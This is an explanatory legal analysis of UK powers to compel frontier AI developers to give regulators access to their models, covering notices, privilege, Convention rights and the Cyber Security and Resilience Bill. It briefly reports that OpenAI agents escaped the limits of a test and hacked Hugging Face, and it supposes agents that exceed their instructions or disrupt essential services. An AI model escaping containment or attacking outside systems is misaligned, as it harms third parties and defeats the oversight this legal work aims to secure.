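# Legal safeguards on compelled access to frontier AI models in UK law

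## What an access notice is and how the UK tests frontier models today

A compelled access notice is a written legal demand that the developer of an AI model give a public body information, documents or the use of the model, with penalties for refusal. British regulators already serve a narrower kind, the information notice, on the banks, social media platforms and other businesses they supervise. An information notice can require a company to hand over information and documents, but it usually doesn't let the regulator use the company's systems. No UK body has a general power to serve an access notice on the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests these models with the developers' agreement.

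A committee of MPs called for a statutory power in November 2026. Ministers have argued against a general AI law, but in October 2026 they said they were considering how to strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill against the risks AI poses to essential services. The bill has been before Parliament since November 2025. Any power to serve access notices would be subject to rules that Parliament and the courts have developed over decades for older powers to demand information. These rules determine what a developer may withhold and what testers may do with what it hands over.

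### From service to penalty

The Data Protection Act 2018 shows how a notice works. The data protection regulator writes to a company, states what information it wants and why, sets a deadline, and explains the consequences of not complying and the right of appeal. The company can comply, ask the regulator to narrow the request, withhold what the law lets it withhold, or appeal to a tribunal. The deadline cannot ordinarily fall before the time for appealing runs out, and an appeal suspends the duty to answer. If the regulator needs the information urgently and gives its reasons, it can cut the wait to 24 hours. Knowingly giving a false answer is a crime. A company that ignores the notice risks a fine of up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It also risks a court order, after which further refusal is contempt.

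Compelling use of a model is more complicated than compelling a document, which is handed over once. The model has to keep running while testers query it, normally on the developer's own computers and with the developer's staff fixing what breaks. The developer therefore has to cooperate throughout the testing, and a reluctant one could comply badly by throttling the testers' queries or giving them an older version. The nearest existing power is in the Online Safety Act 2023, which allows Ofcom, the communications regulator, to require an online service to provide a remote view of its algorithms as they run, including during a test that Ofcom specifies.

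Notice powers are also harder to apply to most frontier developers because they are foreign companies. In *R (KBR Inc) v Director of the Serious Fraud Office* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the Serious Fraud Office could not use its notice power to make a US company hand over documents it held abroad. KBR had no business of its own in Britain, and having British subsidiaries did not bring it within the power. Parliament can extend a notice power overseas, but it has to do so in the legislation.

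A search warrant, by contrast, does not depend on the target's cooperation. A magistrate or judge issues it, usually on evidence that someone has committed an offence, and officers arrive without warning and take what it covers. A regulator can often serve a notice without suspecting any wrongdoing. The notice gives the company warning, but it also requires the company to find the material and explain it. For a frontier model, that explanation is more useful than surprise. Officers could seize a server from a London office, but the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training produces) may be in a data centre in another country, and a seized copy would need specialised hardware and software to run.

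Under a voluntary testing agreement, the developer chooses what to show, when and on what terms, and can stop without penalty. Testers may benefit while the agreement lasts, because engineers who want a test to succeed will probably tell them more than lawyers answering a legal demand would.

### Testing by agreement

AISI dates from November 2023, when leading developers agreed at the government's AI Safety Summit to let it test models before release. Computer Weekly reported that in 2024 the Commons science committee was concerned by suggestions that the institute could not access unreleased models. The committee asked the government which models the institute had tested and whether developers had changed anything as a result.

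The institute's work has grown a good deal since. Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible for AI, said in a written answer of 28 April 2026 that it had tested over 30 models (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). Outsiders cannot easily check how evenly the testing covers different developers. When an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the same early access as Google DeepMind did for Gemini 3, Narayan (2026) replied in January that the government does not give a running commentary on the models under test.

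In September 2026 the arrangement failed for 17 days, by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until US agencies finished their own reviews. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story, gave the aim as making sure that US systems were secure before partners saw the models. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quoted a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies". Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. The Trump administration then reversed its request, and developers could again share models early without going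 against its wishes, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). British law played no part in the loss of access or its return. Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, and that only legislation could change that.

On 12 October, the day after the Telegraph's story, Narayan told the Commons in a written statement (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*) that the government had worked with the developers and the US government to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release. AISI was by then evaluating the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan also wrote that government "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks of what they build. The two statements are in tension. AISI has more than 100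 technical specialists and judges models independently of the developers, but it still relies on the developers to supply those models and, since September, visibly on Washington too. Narayan did not announce a legal right to this access.

### The dispute over a general AI law

Five weeks later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. The second was the lack of statutory powers for model access. The MPs wrote that AISI is not a regulator. As long as companies cooperate only by choice, they warned, AISI cannot be sure of seeing a new model before its release or of hearing about incidents, and nobody has to act if AISI thinks a model is unsafe and the company disagrees. An access notice would address the problem of access before release and could help with the disclosure of incidents. It would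 not ensure that anyone acts on a disagreement, since testers could use one to establish that a model was dangerous and still be unable to delay its release. The committee listed as separate gaps the missing power to restrict or halt deployment and the lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims.

In July the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, had also proposed a dedicated regulator that could compel model access and set conditions for release (MLex, *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group*, 2026). The same month, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, cited the incident in a letter to Narayan and asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough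 (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Ten days later the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), which examined testing by regulators before AI systems reach the market as one of the problems with existing protections. The committee wanted a new oversight body, which Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026) described as one "with teeth".

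Ministers have given several reasons for holding back. The oldest is that the UK should regulate most AI at the point of use, leaving it to whichever regulator already supervises the hospital, bank or employer using it. That works less well for testing before release, when a model has no users and so no regulator of that kind. Narayan has also said that he will not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, traced that remark to Narayan's claim that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, thought this was an overstatement, because a developer that trains on unlicensed material mostly risks a civil claim from the owners. The copyright question has little bearing on access, because British customers use models that companies train elsewhere.

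The weightier objection is that Britain might lose access to the newest models if the law required independent testing before release. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, made this argument to the BBC on 6 December and added that no single country could pass such a law on its own, according to Constantin (2026), in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*. Constantin also cites a Guardian report that officials fear AISI might lose its early access to US tools if a new regulator were created. Reynolds said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks go away, according to Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*. The day before Reynolds spoke, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), had called for developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models before commercial release.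 *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Metreweli compared such testing with safety assessment in aviation and pharmaceuticals, and contrasted AISI's £80 million a year with worldwide AI spending of more than £2 trillion.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, answered Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Both men are predicting how much the British market is worth to a handful of companies, and the September episode is the closest thing to evidence. It shows how easily access by agreement can stop, and that the obstacle may be a foreign government. In that case, a developer that received a British notice would risk a UK penalty if it refused access and the US government's displeasure if it complied. It might welcome a legal duty it could cite if the White House only asked it to withhold access,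 but the duty would help much less against an order.

Reynolds's argument also has more force against a law that made release depend on passing a test than against an access notice, because such a law could delay a product or keep it out of Britain altogether. An access notice need not delay a release, though it would take up the developer's staff time, add some risk of leaks and create a chance that the developer's answers will be used against it. Good safeguards reduce the last two risks, so they directly affect whether ministers' fear would come true.

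The government has not ruled out legislation. In a letter to Byrne of 23 September, Narayan (2026) kept "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The government would prefer to reach an international agreement, the proposed Manchester Compact on AI safety, during the UK's G20 presidency in 2027. Business Quarter reported that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, has kept open the option of domestic protections before talks on the compact conclude.

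### Four safeguards and three Convention rights

UK law already limits what a public body can take by compulsion, and four of its safeguards matter most for an access notice.

Legal professional privilege is the right to withhold confidential communications with lawyers from everyone, including the state. A developer could withhold its lawyer's advice on whether a worrying test result had to be reported, but sending the lawyer a copy of the result would not entitle it to withhold the result itself.

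The privilege against self-incrimination is the right not to be forced to supply evidence of one's own criminal offence. Parliament often replaces it with a use restriction, under which the person must answer but prosecutors may not use the answer against them. This gives testers the information but makes any later prosecution harder.

An access notice must be reasonable and proportionate. The public body must want the material for a purpose its statute allows, and must ask for no more than that purpose needs. A notice for every document a developer holds about a model would probably fail, but one for the model's cyber-attack test results would probably stand.

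The law protects commercially sensitive material after the public body receives it, by controlling how the body stores it, whom it may share it with and what it may publish. A trade secret is not normally a ground for refusing to answer.

Rights in the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty the UK ratified in 1951, underlie all four. The Human Rights Act 1998 gives those rights effect in British courts. Section 6 makes it unlawful for a public authority to act incompatibly with a Convention right, unless an Act of Parliament leaves it no choice, and section 7 allows the victim to sue or raise the point in its defence. AISI, as part of a government department, is a public authority, and so is any regulator that might serve a notice. A company of any nationality can be a victim, because the Convention protects everyone within a state's jurisdiction, but a developer with no presence in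 Britain might have to argue that it is within the UK's jurisdiction.

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair hearing before an independent tribunal when someone faces a criminal charge or has a dispute about their civil rights. The European Court of Human Rights has interpreted Article 6 to include a right not to incriminate oneself. For an access notice, the article matters mainly when a developer contests a penalty or when prosecutors want to use what the developer handed over.

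Article 1 of Protocol 1 to the European Convention on Human Rights protects the possessions of "every natural or legal person", which includes companies. In *Veolia v Nottinghamshire County Council* (2010), a dispute over a waste contract, the Court of Appeal accepted that confidential commercial information could count as a possession. The state may still control the use of property in the general interest if it strikes a fair balance between that interest and the owner's rights.

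Article 8 protects private life, home and correspondence. A public authority may interfere only in accordance with the law, and only as far as necessary for an aim such as national security, public safety or the prevention of crime. A company has less private life than a person, but the European Court has extended the article to business premises and business data. *Bernh Larsen Holding v Norway* (2013) is the case closest to an access notice. Norwegian tax inspectors demanded a copy of everything on a server that three companies shared, and the companies objected that most of it had nothing to do with tax. The court agreed that the demand interfered with their Article 8 rights, but ruled against them because Norwegian law had adequate safeguards against abuse.

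## Putting the power in an Act or in regulations, and what a court can do to each

A developer that receives an access notice can challenge the notice, the regulations that authorise it, or the Act of Parliament behind both. UK courts can cancel a notice or regulations, but they cannot strike down an Act. Whoever drafts an access power therefore has good reason to settle the contentious points in the Act. Ministers often prefer regulations because they can make and change them faster than Parliament can pass a bill, which is an advantage when the technology changes every few months.

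### Acts, regulations and notices

Section 3 of the Human Rights Act 1998 requires courts to read an Act compatibly with Convention rights "so far as it is possible to do so", and judges have stretched wording a long way under it. In *Ghaidan v Godin-Mendoza* (2004), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that a housing law about people living together as husband and wife also covered a gay couple. A court might similarly read a power to demand "any information" as excluding answers that would make a later trial unfair. But section 3 does not let a court reverse a choice that Parliament plainly made. If an Act expressly gave developers no right of appeal, a court could not add one.

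If no compatible reading is possible, section 4 allows the High Court or a higher court to declare the Act incompatible with the Convention. The declaration embarrasses the government and lets ministers amend the Act by a fast procedure, but the Act stays in force. A developer that won a declaration would still have to comply with the notice and pay any penalty for refusing.

*A v Home Secretary* (2004) shows how differently the courts treat an Act and an order made by a minister. The government was holding foreign terrorism suspects without trial under a 2001 Act, and a minister had made an order suspending the UK's Convention obligations on liberty to allow this. The House of Lords quashed the order but could only declare the Act's detention power incompatible with Convention rights. Some of the men were still in prison when Parliament replaced that power in March 2005.

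Ministers make regulations under a power in a parent Act. A court can quash regulations, even ones Parliament has approved, if they go beyond that power or breach a Convention right when the parent Act did not require the breach. In 2023 the Home Secretary used a power to define "serious disruption", the threshold at which police may restrict a protest, as anything more than minor. Both Houses approved the regulations, and the campaign group Liberty challenged them. The High Court quashed them in 2024 because "serious" could not mean "more than minor", and the Court of Appeal upheld the ruling in 2025.

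A developer can usually challenge regulations without starting its own case, by waiting until the regulator tries to enforce a penalty and then arguing that the regulations were never valid. This is risky, because the penalty stands if the argument fails.

Quashing a single notice does the regulator much less damage than quashing the regulations. A court can quash a notice because the regulator asked for something the legislation does not cover, asked for too much, or ignored a required step. The regulator can often correct the fault and serve another notice. If the court quashes the regulations, every notice served under them is open to challenge, and testers may have to stop tests already under way.

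### General words and fundamental rights

Disputes about regulations are usually about how much a general phrase in the parent Act allows. Courts apply the principle of legality, under which general words do not remove fundamental rights. Parliament can remove such a right only expressly or by necessary implication, which means that the rest of the Act's wording allows no other conclusion. It isn't enough that removing the right would make the Act work better.

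The best-known statement of the principle comes from *R v Home Secretary, ex p Simms* (1999). Two men serving life sentences for murder said they were innocent and wanted journalists to investigate. The Home Secretary let journalists visit prisoners only if they promised not to publish anything the prisoners said. The prison legislation gave him wide powers to regulate prisons and did not mention journalists. The House of Lords held that those powers did not extend to a blanket ban on interviews, because free speech was the prisoners' practical route to challenging their convictions.

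In *Simms*, Lord Hoffmann accepted that Parliament can legislate against fundamental rights, but said it must "squarely confront what it is doing and accept the political cost". He worried that MPs and peers might pass a broadly worded power without noticing everything it could permit. The courts therefore presume that even very general words leave basic rights intact. In *Morgan Grenfell* (2002), the House of Lords applied the same presumption to legal professional privilege.

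*Ahmed v HM Treasury* (2010) is the more direct warning for ministers who plan to rely on regulations. The United Nations Act 1946 lets the government make whatever orders are "necessary or expedient" to carry out certain decisions of the UN Security Council. The government used that power to make an order allowing the Treasury to freeze the assets of anyone it had reasonable grounds to suspect of involvement in terrorism. People whose assets were frozen needed permission to spend their own money, and their families had to account for household shopping. Lord Hope described those affected as "effectively prisoners of the state".

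The Security Council had told states to freeze the assets of people who commit or support terrorism, but the Treasury's order went further and allowed freezes on reasonable suspicion. The Supreme Court held that the general words of the 1946 Act could not authorise this lower threshold, given the order's effect on people's property and private lives, and quashed the order. It also quashed part of a second order, which froze the assets of people on a UN list and left them no effective way to contest their listing in court.

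The Treasury asked the judges to delay the effect of the ruling, and they refused. About two weeks after the judgment, Parliament passed an emergency Act that temporarily treated the terrorism orders as valid, and it passed a fuller Act in December. The government kept its asset freezes, but it had to ask Parliament for them openly. Since 2022, courts have had a statutory power to suspend a quashing order or limit its retrospective effect, so a government in the same position today might get the delay.

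The third case, *Privacy International v Investigatory Powers Tribunal* (2021), concerned hacking of devices by GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. GCHQ relied on section 5 of the Intelligence Services Act 1994, which allows a minister to authorise interference with property that the warrant specifies. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints against the agencies, had accepted that one warrant could cover a broad class of property. The High Court disagreed, relying on the common law's hostility to general warrants, which goes back to *Entick v Carrington* (1765), when the King's messengers had broken into a writer's house and taken his papers. The court held that a section 5 warrant had to be specific enough for an officer to tell from its wording whose property, or which property, it covered. Parliament had meanwhile created express powers for bulk hacking, with their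 own safeguards, in the Investigatory Powers Act 2016.

An access power that let inspectors enter a developer's office and copy "any relevant system" would have a similar problem if the parent Act did no more than allow "inspection", because the inspectors would decide for themselves what to take. The 2021 ruling matters more for entry and seizure than for notices, because GCHQ's targets did not know about the warrants, while a company that receives a notice can read it, ask what it covers and go to court. The company could still challenge a broad notice as disproportionate.

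The principle protects only rights that the common law treats as fundamental, such as access to a court, confidential legal advice and freedom from unauthorised entry. In 2022 the Supreme Court declined to use it to quash a fee of more than £1,000 for registering a child as a British citizen, partly because the child's entitlement to register came from statute rather than the common law. A developer would probably struggle to argue that its training methods fall outside general words simply because they are commercially valuable.

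### What the AI agent clause allows

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was not originally an AI bill, updates the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018. Those regulations impose security and incident-reporting duties on operators of essential services and some digital businesses. In the Lords debate of 14 July 2026, reproduced by Westminster Brief, the government said it planned to regulate large data centres, companies that control electricity flows to smart appliances, and large and medium-sized providers of outsourced IT support.

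The government added AI agents to the bill late. Narayan announced on 12 October that the government would set up a specialist capability to respond to major incidents involving AI agents, and said it had to prepare for agents that behave unexpectedly or exceed their instructions. A week later the government tabled a new clause. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the clause is meant to help understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from happening again, and that regulations and consultation with industry will follow. The Lords agreed the clause on 26 October and are due to consider it again on 7 December.

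The clause gives ministers the power to set up an inspection system through regulations, rather than setting one up itself. Those regulations could appoint inspectors and let them enter premises, seize material, run tests and interview people, with penalties for failing to comply. They could also require developers to test their own models, according to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*.

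A testing power gives testers much more than an ordinary information notice. A regulator investigating an AI agent that had shut down part of a hospital's network could use an information power to ask for the logs. With a testing power, it could also put the agent in a copy of the same situation and see whether it does the same thing again. The logs cover only one incident, and agents do not always repeat their behaviour, so investigators may need many runs to tell whether the shutdown was a rare accident or something the agent does often.

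The clause leaves important definitions to the regulations, including whether an "incident" must cause actual disruption or could be a near miss. The bill's general definition, written for cyber attacks and system failures, covers events "capable of" having an adverse effect. Baroness Neville-Jones proposed narrowing this to events "likely to" have one, in an amendment in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). If ministers used the wider wording for AI agents, inspectors could perhaps investigate an agent that tried to break into a power company and failed. The narrower wording might exclude it.

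An earlier proposed amendment shows that Parliament could define the trigger in the bill itself. *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026) proposed emergency powers that would apply only if ministers had reasonable grounds to believe that something had compromised a relevant network or information system, and that an AI system used or deployed by a data centre had caused or contributed to the compromise. The Commons had not considered the amendment by early June. Its definition would miss an agent running outside a data centre, but a court could compare a minister's decision with it. Where the definition is in regulations, the minister using the power also has a large part in deciding what it covers.

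Ministers' power to define a term in an Act is limited even when the Act grants it expressly. In Liberty's case the Home Secretary had an express power to define "serious disruption" but lost because the definition was not a possible meaning of the words in the Act. Similarly, if the clause refers to an AI "incident", regulations could not treat the routine release of a new model as one.

Peers had already objected to how much the bill leaves to ministers. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, tabled amendments to remove ministers' powers to rewrite parts of the Act through regulations, including the rules on consultation and parliamentary scrutiny of codes of practice. He was following recommendations from the Lords committee that reviews delegated powers. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) also contains his proposal for an open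 consultation of at least eight weeks before ministers make certain regulations under the bill, and a reference to a new clause giving AISI "standards, inspection and enforcement powers". The government tabled its own clause on AI agents later.

Smith objected that the clause came so late that 26 October was probably the only real chance to scrutinise it. MPs had finished their detailed work on the bill before it reached the Lords in June, so they can examine the clause only as one of the changes the Lords send back. Limited scrutiny does not make the clause invalid, because courts do not review how thoroughly Parliament debated an Act, but it does make Lord Hoffmann's concern more pressing. If few members considered whether inspectors could demand a lawyer's advice or a self-incriminating answer, a court has little reason to think that Parliament meant to allow it.

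### Which developers it could reach

According to the government's factsheet, the clause covers only incidents that involve AI agents and affect essential services. On that reading, an inspector would usually start with the operator, such as an electricity company, and go to the developer if the model seemed to be the cause. The clause would not help AISI test a model before release, because no incident would have happened yet. It would not have helped when early access stopped in September. It is also unclear whether it would have covered the July attack on Hugging Face, unless that attack had also affected an essential service.

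Smith reads it much more widely, as a power over AI companies "located anywhere in the world". Her argument depends on the bill's category of critical supplier, a company that a regulator can designate because essential services rely on it. Smith argues that if an energy company or data centre uses an AI model, or a product built on an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), both the model and its developer could come within the bill. She fears that the extra friction will delay British access to new models, and cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the US, developers had delayed or withheld 7% of releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. Those figures describe delays under existing rules, so they don't measure how many more the clause would cause.

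Her reading is plausible for some developers and weak for others. To designate a critical supplier under the bill as introduced, a regulator must find that the company supplies a regulated business directly and relies on network and information systems to do so. It must also find that an incident affecting those systems could disrupt the service, with a significant effect on the economy or daily life. A developer that runs a model on its own servers and sells access to a grid operator could meet these conditions if the operator depended on the model heavily enough. A developer that published its weights a year ago and has no contract with the operator would be very hard to designate, because nothing that happened to the developer's systems would affect the copy the operator had downloaded.

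Many companies buy models through a cloud provider, so their direct supplier is the cloud provider rather than the developer. Amendment 15A, in UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, would let regulators reach suppliers that act through intermediaries, which would cover more developers. An amendment proposed by Lord Ravensdale would narrow the power. It would stop a regulator from designating a supplier solely because one operator depends on it, and would make the regulator consider how easily customers could switch. Frontier developers could then argue that they are less critical because customers can switch to a competitor's model, though a hospital that has built its procedures around one model may not be able to switch quickly.

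Another possible route is the bill's definition of a "relevant digital service", which includes search engines. Before the new clause appeared, Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones tabled an amendment adding "an AI product or service" to find out whether the definition already covered large language models and AI agents. The new clause could also have its own scope if ministers use the regulations to define who must answer to inspectors.

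A factsheet would not settle the matter in court. Judges begin with the words of the Act. They may read the government's explanatory notes for context, and they may consider a minister's statement in Parliament if the Act is ambiguous and the statement is clear. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025) describes the bill as introduced in November 2025, so it does not cover a clause tabled eleven months later, although the government can revise the notes. If ministers intend the narrow reading, it would be safest to put it in the text.

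Foreign companies could also rely on *KBR*, unless the legislation extends the power overseas. For example, government amendments tabled in the Lords by Baroness Lloyd of Effra proposed new powers over vendors that pose a risk to national security, which would expressly apply whether or not the vendor is established in the UK. Such wording would let a minister impose a penalty on a company in San Francisco, but British inspectors still could not enter its offices without American permission.

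### What regulations can supply

Some lawyers would say that regulations cannot supply an important safeguard, or the words needed to override a right, if the Act leaves them out. They are mostly right about overrides. Suppose an Act lets ministers make regulations "about interviews", and the regulations then require engineers to disclose legal advice that their employer received. A court would almost certainly hold that the general words did not authorise this, as in *Ahmed*. Consulting industry and getting approval from both Houses would not fix the regulations, because the problem lies in the parent Act.

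The position on the privilege against self-incrimination is less certain. Courts have sometimes held that a power to question people removes the privilege by necessary implication, because an investigation into possible wrongdoing would fail if everyone involved could refuse to answer. Ministers could make that argument about interviews after an AI incident. But the dispute would arise only after someone had refused to answer, and it would hold up the investigation, whereas one sentence in the Act would avoid it.

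Safeguards are different, because a rule that limits an inspector's power does not take away anyone's rights. Regulations can require inspectors to give reasons, ask for no more than they need, or hear the developer first. When judges decide whether an interference with Convention rights is properly governed by law, they look at regulations and published policies as well as Acts. But the rules must restrain officials in practice. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled against a force's use of live facial recognition because its policies left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where to put the cameras.

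A later minister can remove a safeguard in regulations by making new regulations, perhaps just after an alarming incident. A developer deciding how openly to talk to inspectors would have to allow for that. Some safeguards also depend on people other than the inspectors. For example, a rule that prosecutors may not use a compelled answer changes what evidence a criminal court can hear, and a general power to make regulations about inspections may not extend to that.

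The government's proposed amendments on vendor directions show that urgency does not rule out safeguards in an Act. A minister could order an operator to stop using a supplier's equipment, but only if the minister considers the order necessary and its requirements proportionate. The minister would normally have to give reasons, allow a reasonable time for compliance, and consult both the operator and the supplier first. The amendments allow exceptions for national security. Regulations would still decide which operators the power covers, and both Houses would normally have to approve them in advance.

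The table applies these rules to regulations that ministers might make for an AI access power.

| What the regulations would do | If the Act expressly allows it | If the Act has only general words |
|---|---|---|
| Let inspectors enter premises and seize equipment | Valid, but each use must still be proportionate | Probably invalid |
| Require a developer to let inspectors test a model | Valid | Uncertain; a power to obtain "information" may not cover use of a system |
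| Override legal professional privilege | Valid, subject to Convention rights | Almost certainly invalid |
| Override the privilege against self-incrimination | Valid, but a fair trial may require limits on use | Uncertain; depends on necessary implication |
| Add a proportionality test or a right to be heard | Valid | Usually valid, but a later minister can remove it |
| Stop prosecutors from using compelled answers | Valid | Doubtful |

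Even if the final Act overrode neither privilege, inspectors could still measure what an agent does, because the clause expressly provides for tests and running a model does not require engineers to incriminate themselves or lawyers to hand over their files. Inspectors would have more trouble finding out what the developer knew about the agent's behaviour before the incident. If ministers later decided that they needed those answers, they would probably have to go back to Parliament for the power to compel them.

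## Writing the test each notice must meet: purpose, reasonable need and proportionality

An official with an express power to serve a notice can still lose in court if the notice was served for the wrong purpose or required more than its purpose justified. The drafter of the power can prevent much of this by specifying the purposes a notice may serve, how much need an official must show before serving one, and what the notice must contain. Judges also apply their own proportionality test when a notice interferes with a Convention right, so the drafter should write the power with that test in mind.

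### The purpose of a notice

A public body may use a power only for the purposes of the Act that grants it. In *Padfield v Minister of Agriculture* (1968), dairy farmers complained about milk prices, and the minister refused to refer their complaint to the committee that Parliament had created for such disputes. The House of Lords ruled against him because he had used his discretion to frustrate the Act. If officials served an access notice to help a British company copy an American developer's training methods, the notice would fail for the same reason.

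When an Act does not state a purpose, judges infer one from the rest of the Act, and neither side can be sure in advance what they will decide. A very general purpose is not much better. Narayan's point that government cannot rely solely on AI companies supports creating an access power, but as the purpose of a single notice it would justify almost any question about any model. With a specific purpose, such as "to assess whether a model can carry out cyber attacks on essential services", the official, the developer and the judge can check each demand against it.

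The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill takes the narrower approach for information notices. Under new regulation 15, in the UK Parliament's text of the bill as introduced, a regulator may ask only for what it needs to exercise its functions under the regulations, or to decide whether to exercise them. The second purpose lets a regulator ask questions before it knows whether it has a case. For example, the energy regulator could ask an AI developer how heavily an electricity company relies on its model, to decide whether to designate the developer as a critical supplier, even if the developer is not already a regulated business. A regulator can send a notice to anyone who seems likely to have the information, whether or not they are established in the UK and wherever they store it, which avoids the problem that caused the Serious Fraud Office to lose in *KBR*.

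Regulators could not use regulation 15 to check a model's general safety before release, because that is not one of their functions under the regulations. AISI has no functions under them, so legislation giving it such a power would first have to give it functions.

The government has already had to tighten a statement of purpose elsewhere in the bill. Clause 43 lets a minister who sees a risk to national security order a regulated company to do "a particular thing". As introduced, the clause did not expressly require the thing to reduce that risk. In August, Baroness Lloyd tabled an amendment, listed by UK Parliament for the Lords committee, that would let a minister give an order only "with a view to eliminating, reducing or mitigating" the risk that triggered it.

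### How much need the official must show

If an Act provides only that a regulator "may require information", the main limit on each notice, apart from its purpose, is the common-law rule against unreasonable decisions. The rule comes from *Associated Provincial Picture Houses v Wednesbury Corporation* (1947), in which a council allowed a cinema to open on Sundays on condition that it admitted no children under 15. The Court of Appeal upheld the condition and said it would intervene only if a decision was so unreasonable that no reasonable authority could have made it. The official must make sensible enquiries, consider what is relevant and ignore what isn't. A developer challenging a notice has to prove that the official went wrong, and will usually fail if the official can give a coherent reason.

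New regulation 15 sets a stricter test. The regulator may demand only such information or documents "as it reasonably requires", and clause 46 uses the same wording for ministers' national security functions. An official must be able to connect each item to a function and explain how it would help, but the item doesn't have to be indispensable. HM Revenue and Customs has a similarly worded power to check a taxpayer's affairs, and tribunals hearing appeals against its notices can strike out one item and leave the rest.

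Narayan described the test a little more loosely when MPs examined the bill in February. *Clause 20* (2026), a parliamentary debate republished on TheyWorkForYou, records him saying that regulators could collect any information they "might reasonably require". A regulator would be unwise to rely on "might", because a court would apply the words of the legislation.

Clause 43 appears to set the strictest test. A minister may give an order only if they consider it "necessary and proportionate in the interests of national security". In *Handyside v United Kingdom* (1976), the European Court of Human Rights treated "necessary" as weaker than "indispensable" but stronger than "useful". An official therefore has to show a real need, explain why a milder step would not meet it, and justify the burden on the company.

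The word "considers" weakens that protection. Under clause 43, a court would decide whether the minister genuinely and rationally thought the order necessary, whereas under regulation 15 it would decide whether the regulator did reasonably require the information. If no Convention right is at stake, a judge might examine an information notice more closely than a national security order. To give "necessary and proportionate" its full effect, a drafter should write "if the notice is necessary and proportionate" and leave out "considers".

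The government's proposed orders about risky vendors also improve on clause 43 by making the need for an order and the proportionality of its requirements separate conditions. This suits an access notice, which may contain a dozen demands, because an overall need to test a model does not justify every one of them. A separate proportionality condition requires the official to check the demands themselves.

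Clause 47, which covers inspections to check whether a company is obeying a national security order, is at the other extreme. An inspector may enter business premises on reasonable grounds to believe that entry "may be expedient" for the inspection. In TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 45* (2026), Narayan defended the inspection power by saying that ministers sometimes cannot verify compliance unless someone visits in person. That explains why inspectors need to enter, but not why the threshold is so low. In *Gillan and Quinton v United Kingdom* (2010), the European Court ruled against a stop-and-search power that senior police officers could activate when they thought it "expedient" for preventing terrorism. The court said that the word meant no more than "helpful". Clause 47 is safer than that power because it applies only after a company has been given an order, but its wording would be a poor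 model for AI inspections.

| Threshold | What the official must show | A demand that would probably fail |
|---|---|---|
| Common-law unreasonableness | A proper purpose, sensible enquiries and a coherent reason | Training methods wanted for a competitor |
| "Reasonably requires" | How each item helps with a stated function | A customer list, for a test of hacking ability |
| "Necessary and proportionate" | A real need that milder steps would not meet, and a justified burden | Two months' use of a model when two weeks would do |
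| "May be expedient" | That the step could be helpful | Very little |

"Reasonably requires" is probably a sufficient threshold for notices demanding documents and test results. "Necessary and proportionate" is the better threshold for notices demanding use of a model, which burdens the developer more and exposes more of its secrets. The stricter wording would limit testers little, because the Human Rights Act already requires proportionality whenever a notice interferes with a Convention right. It would mainly help a foreign developer that might struggle to show that the Convention covers it.

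A threshold can also be too high. Lord Clement-Jones's proposed powers for AISI, in UK Parliament's August list, would apply where a frontier system's capabilities "pose a material risk" to the networks that essential services use. AISI might need to inspect the model to find out whether it poses such a risk, but the developer could argue that this wording requires AISI to prove the risk first. "Reasonable grounds to suspect that the model may pose a material risk" would avoid this problem. AISI could meet that test with evidence from an earlier version of the model or from a competitor's model of similar ability.

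### What the notice must contain

In an information notice under new regulation 15, the regulator must describe the information or documents, explain why it wants them, set the form and deadline for providing them, and warn of the possible consequences of not complying. These details let the developer check whether the request falls within the regulator's power. For example, if the regulator cites a suspected weakness in a hospital's network but includes the research team's salaries among the items it wants, the developer can see that this item does not fit the stated reason.

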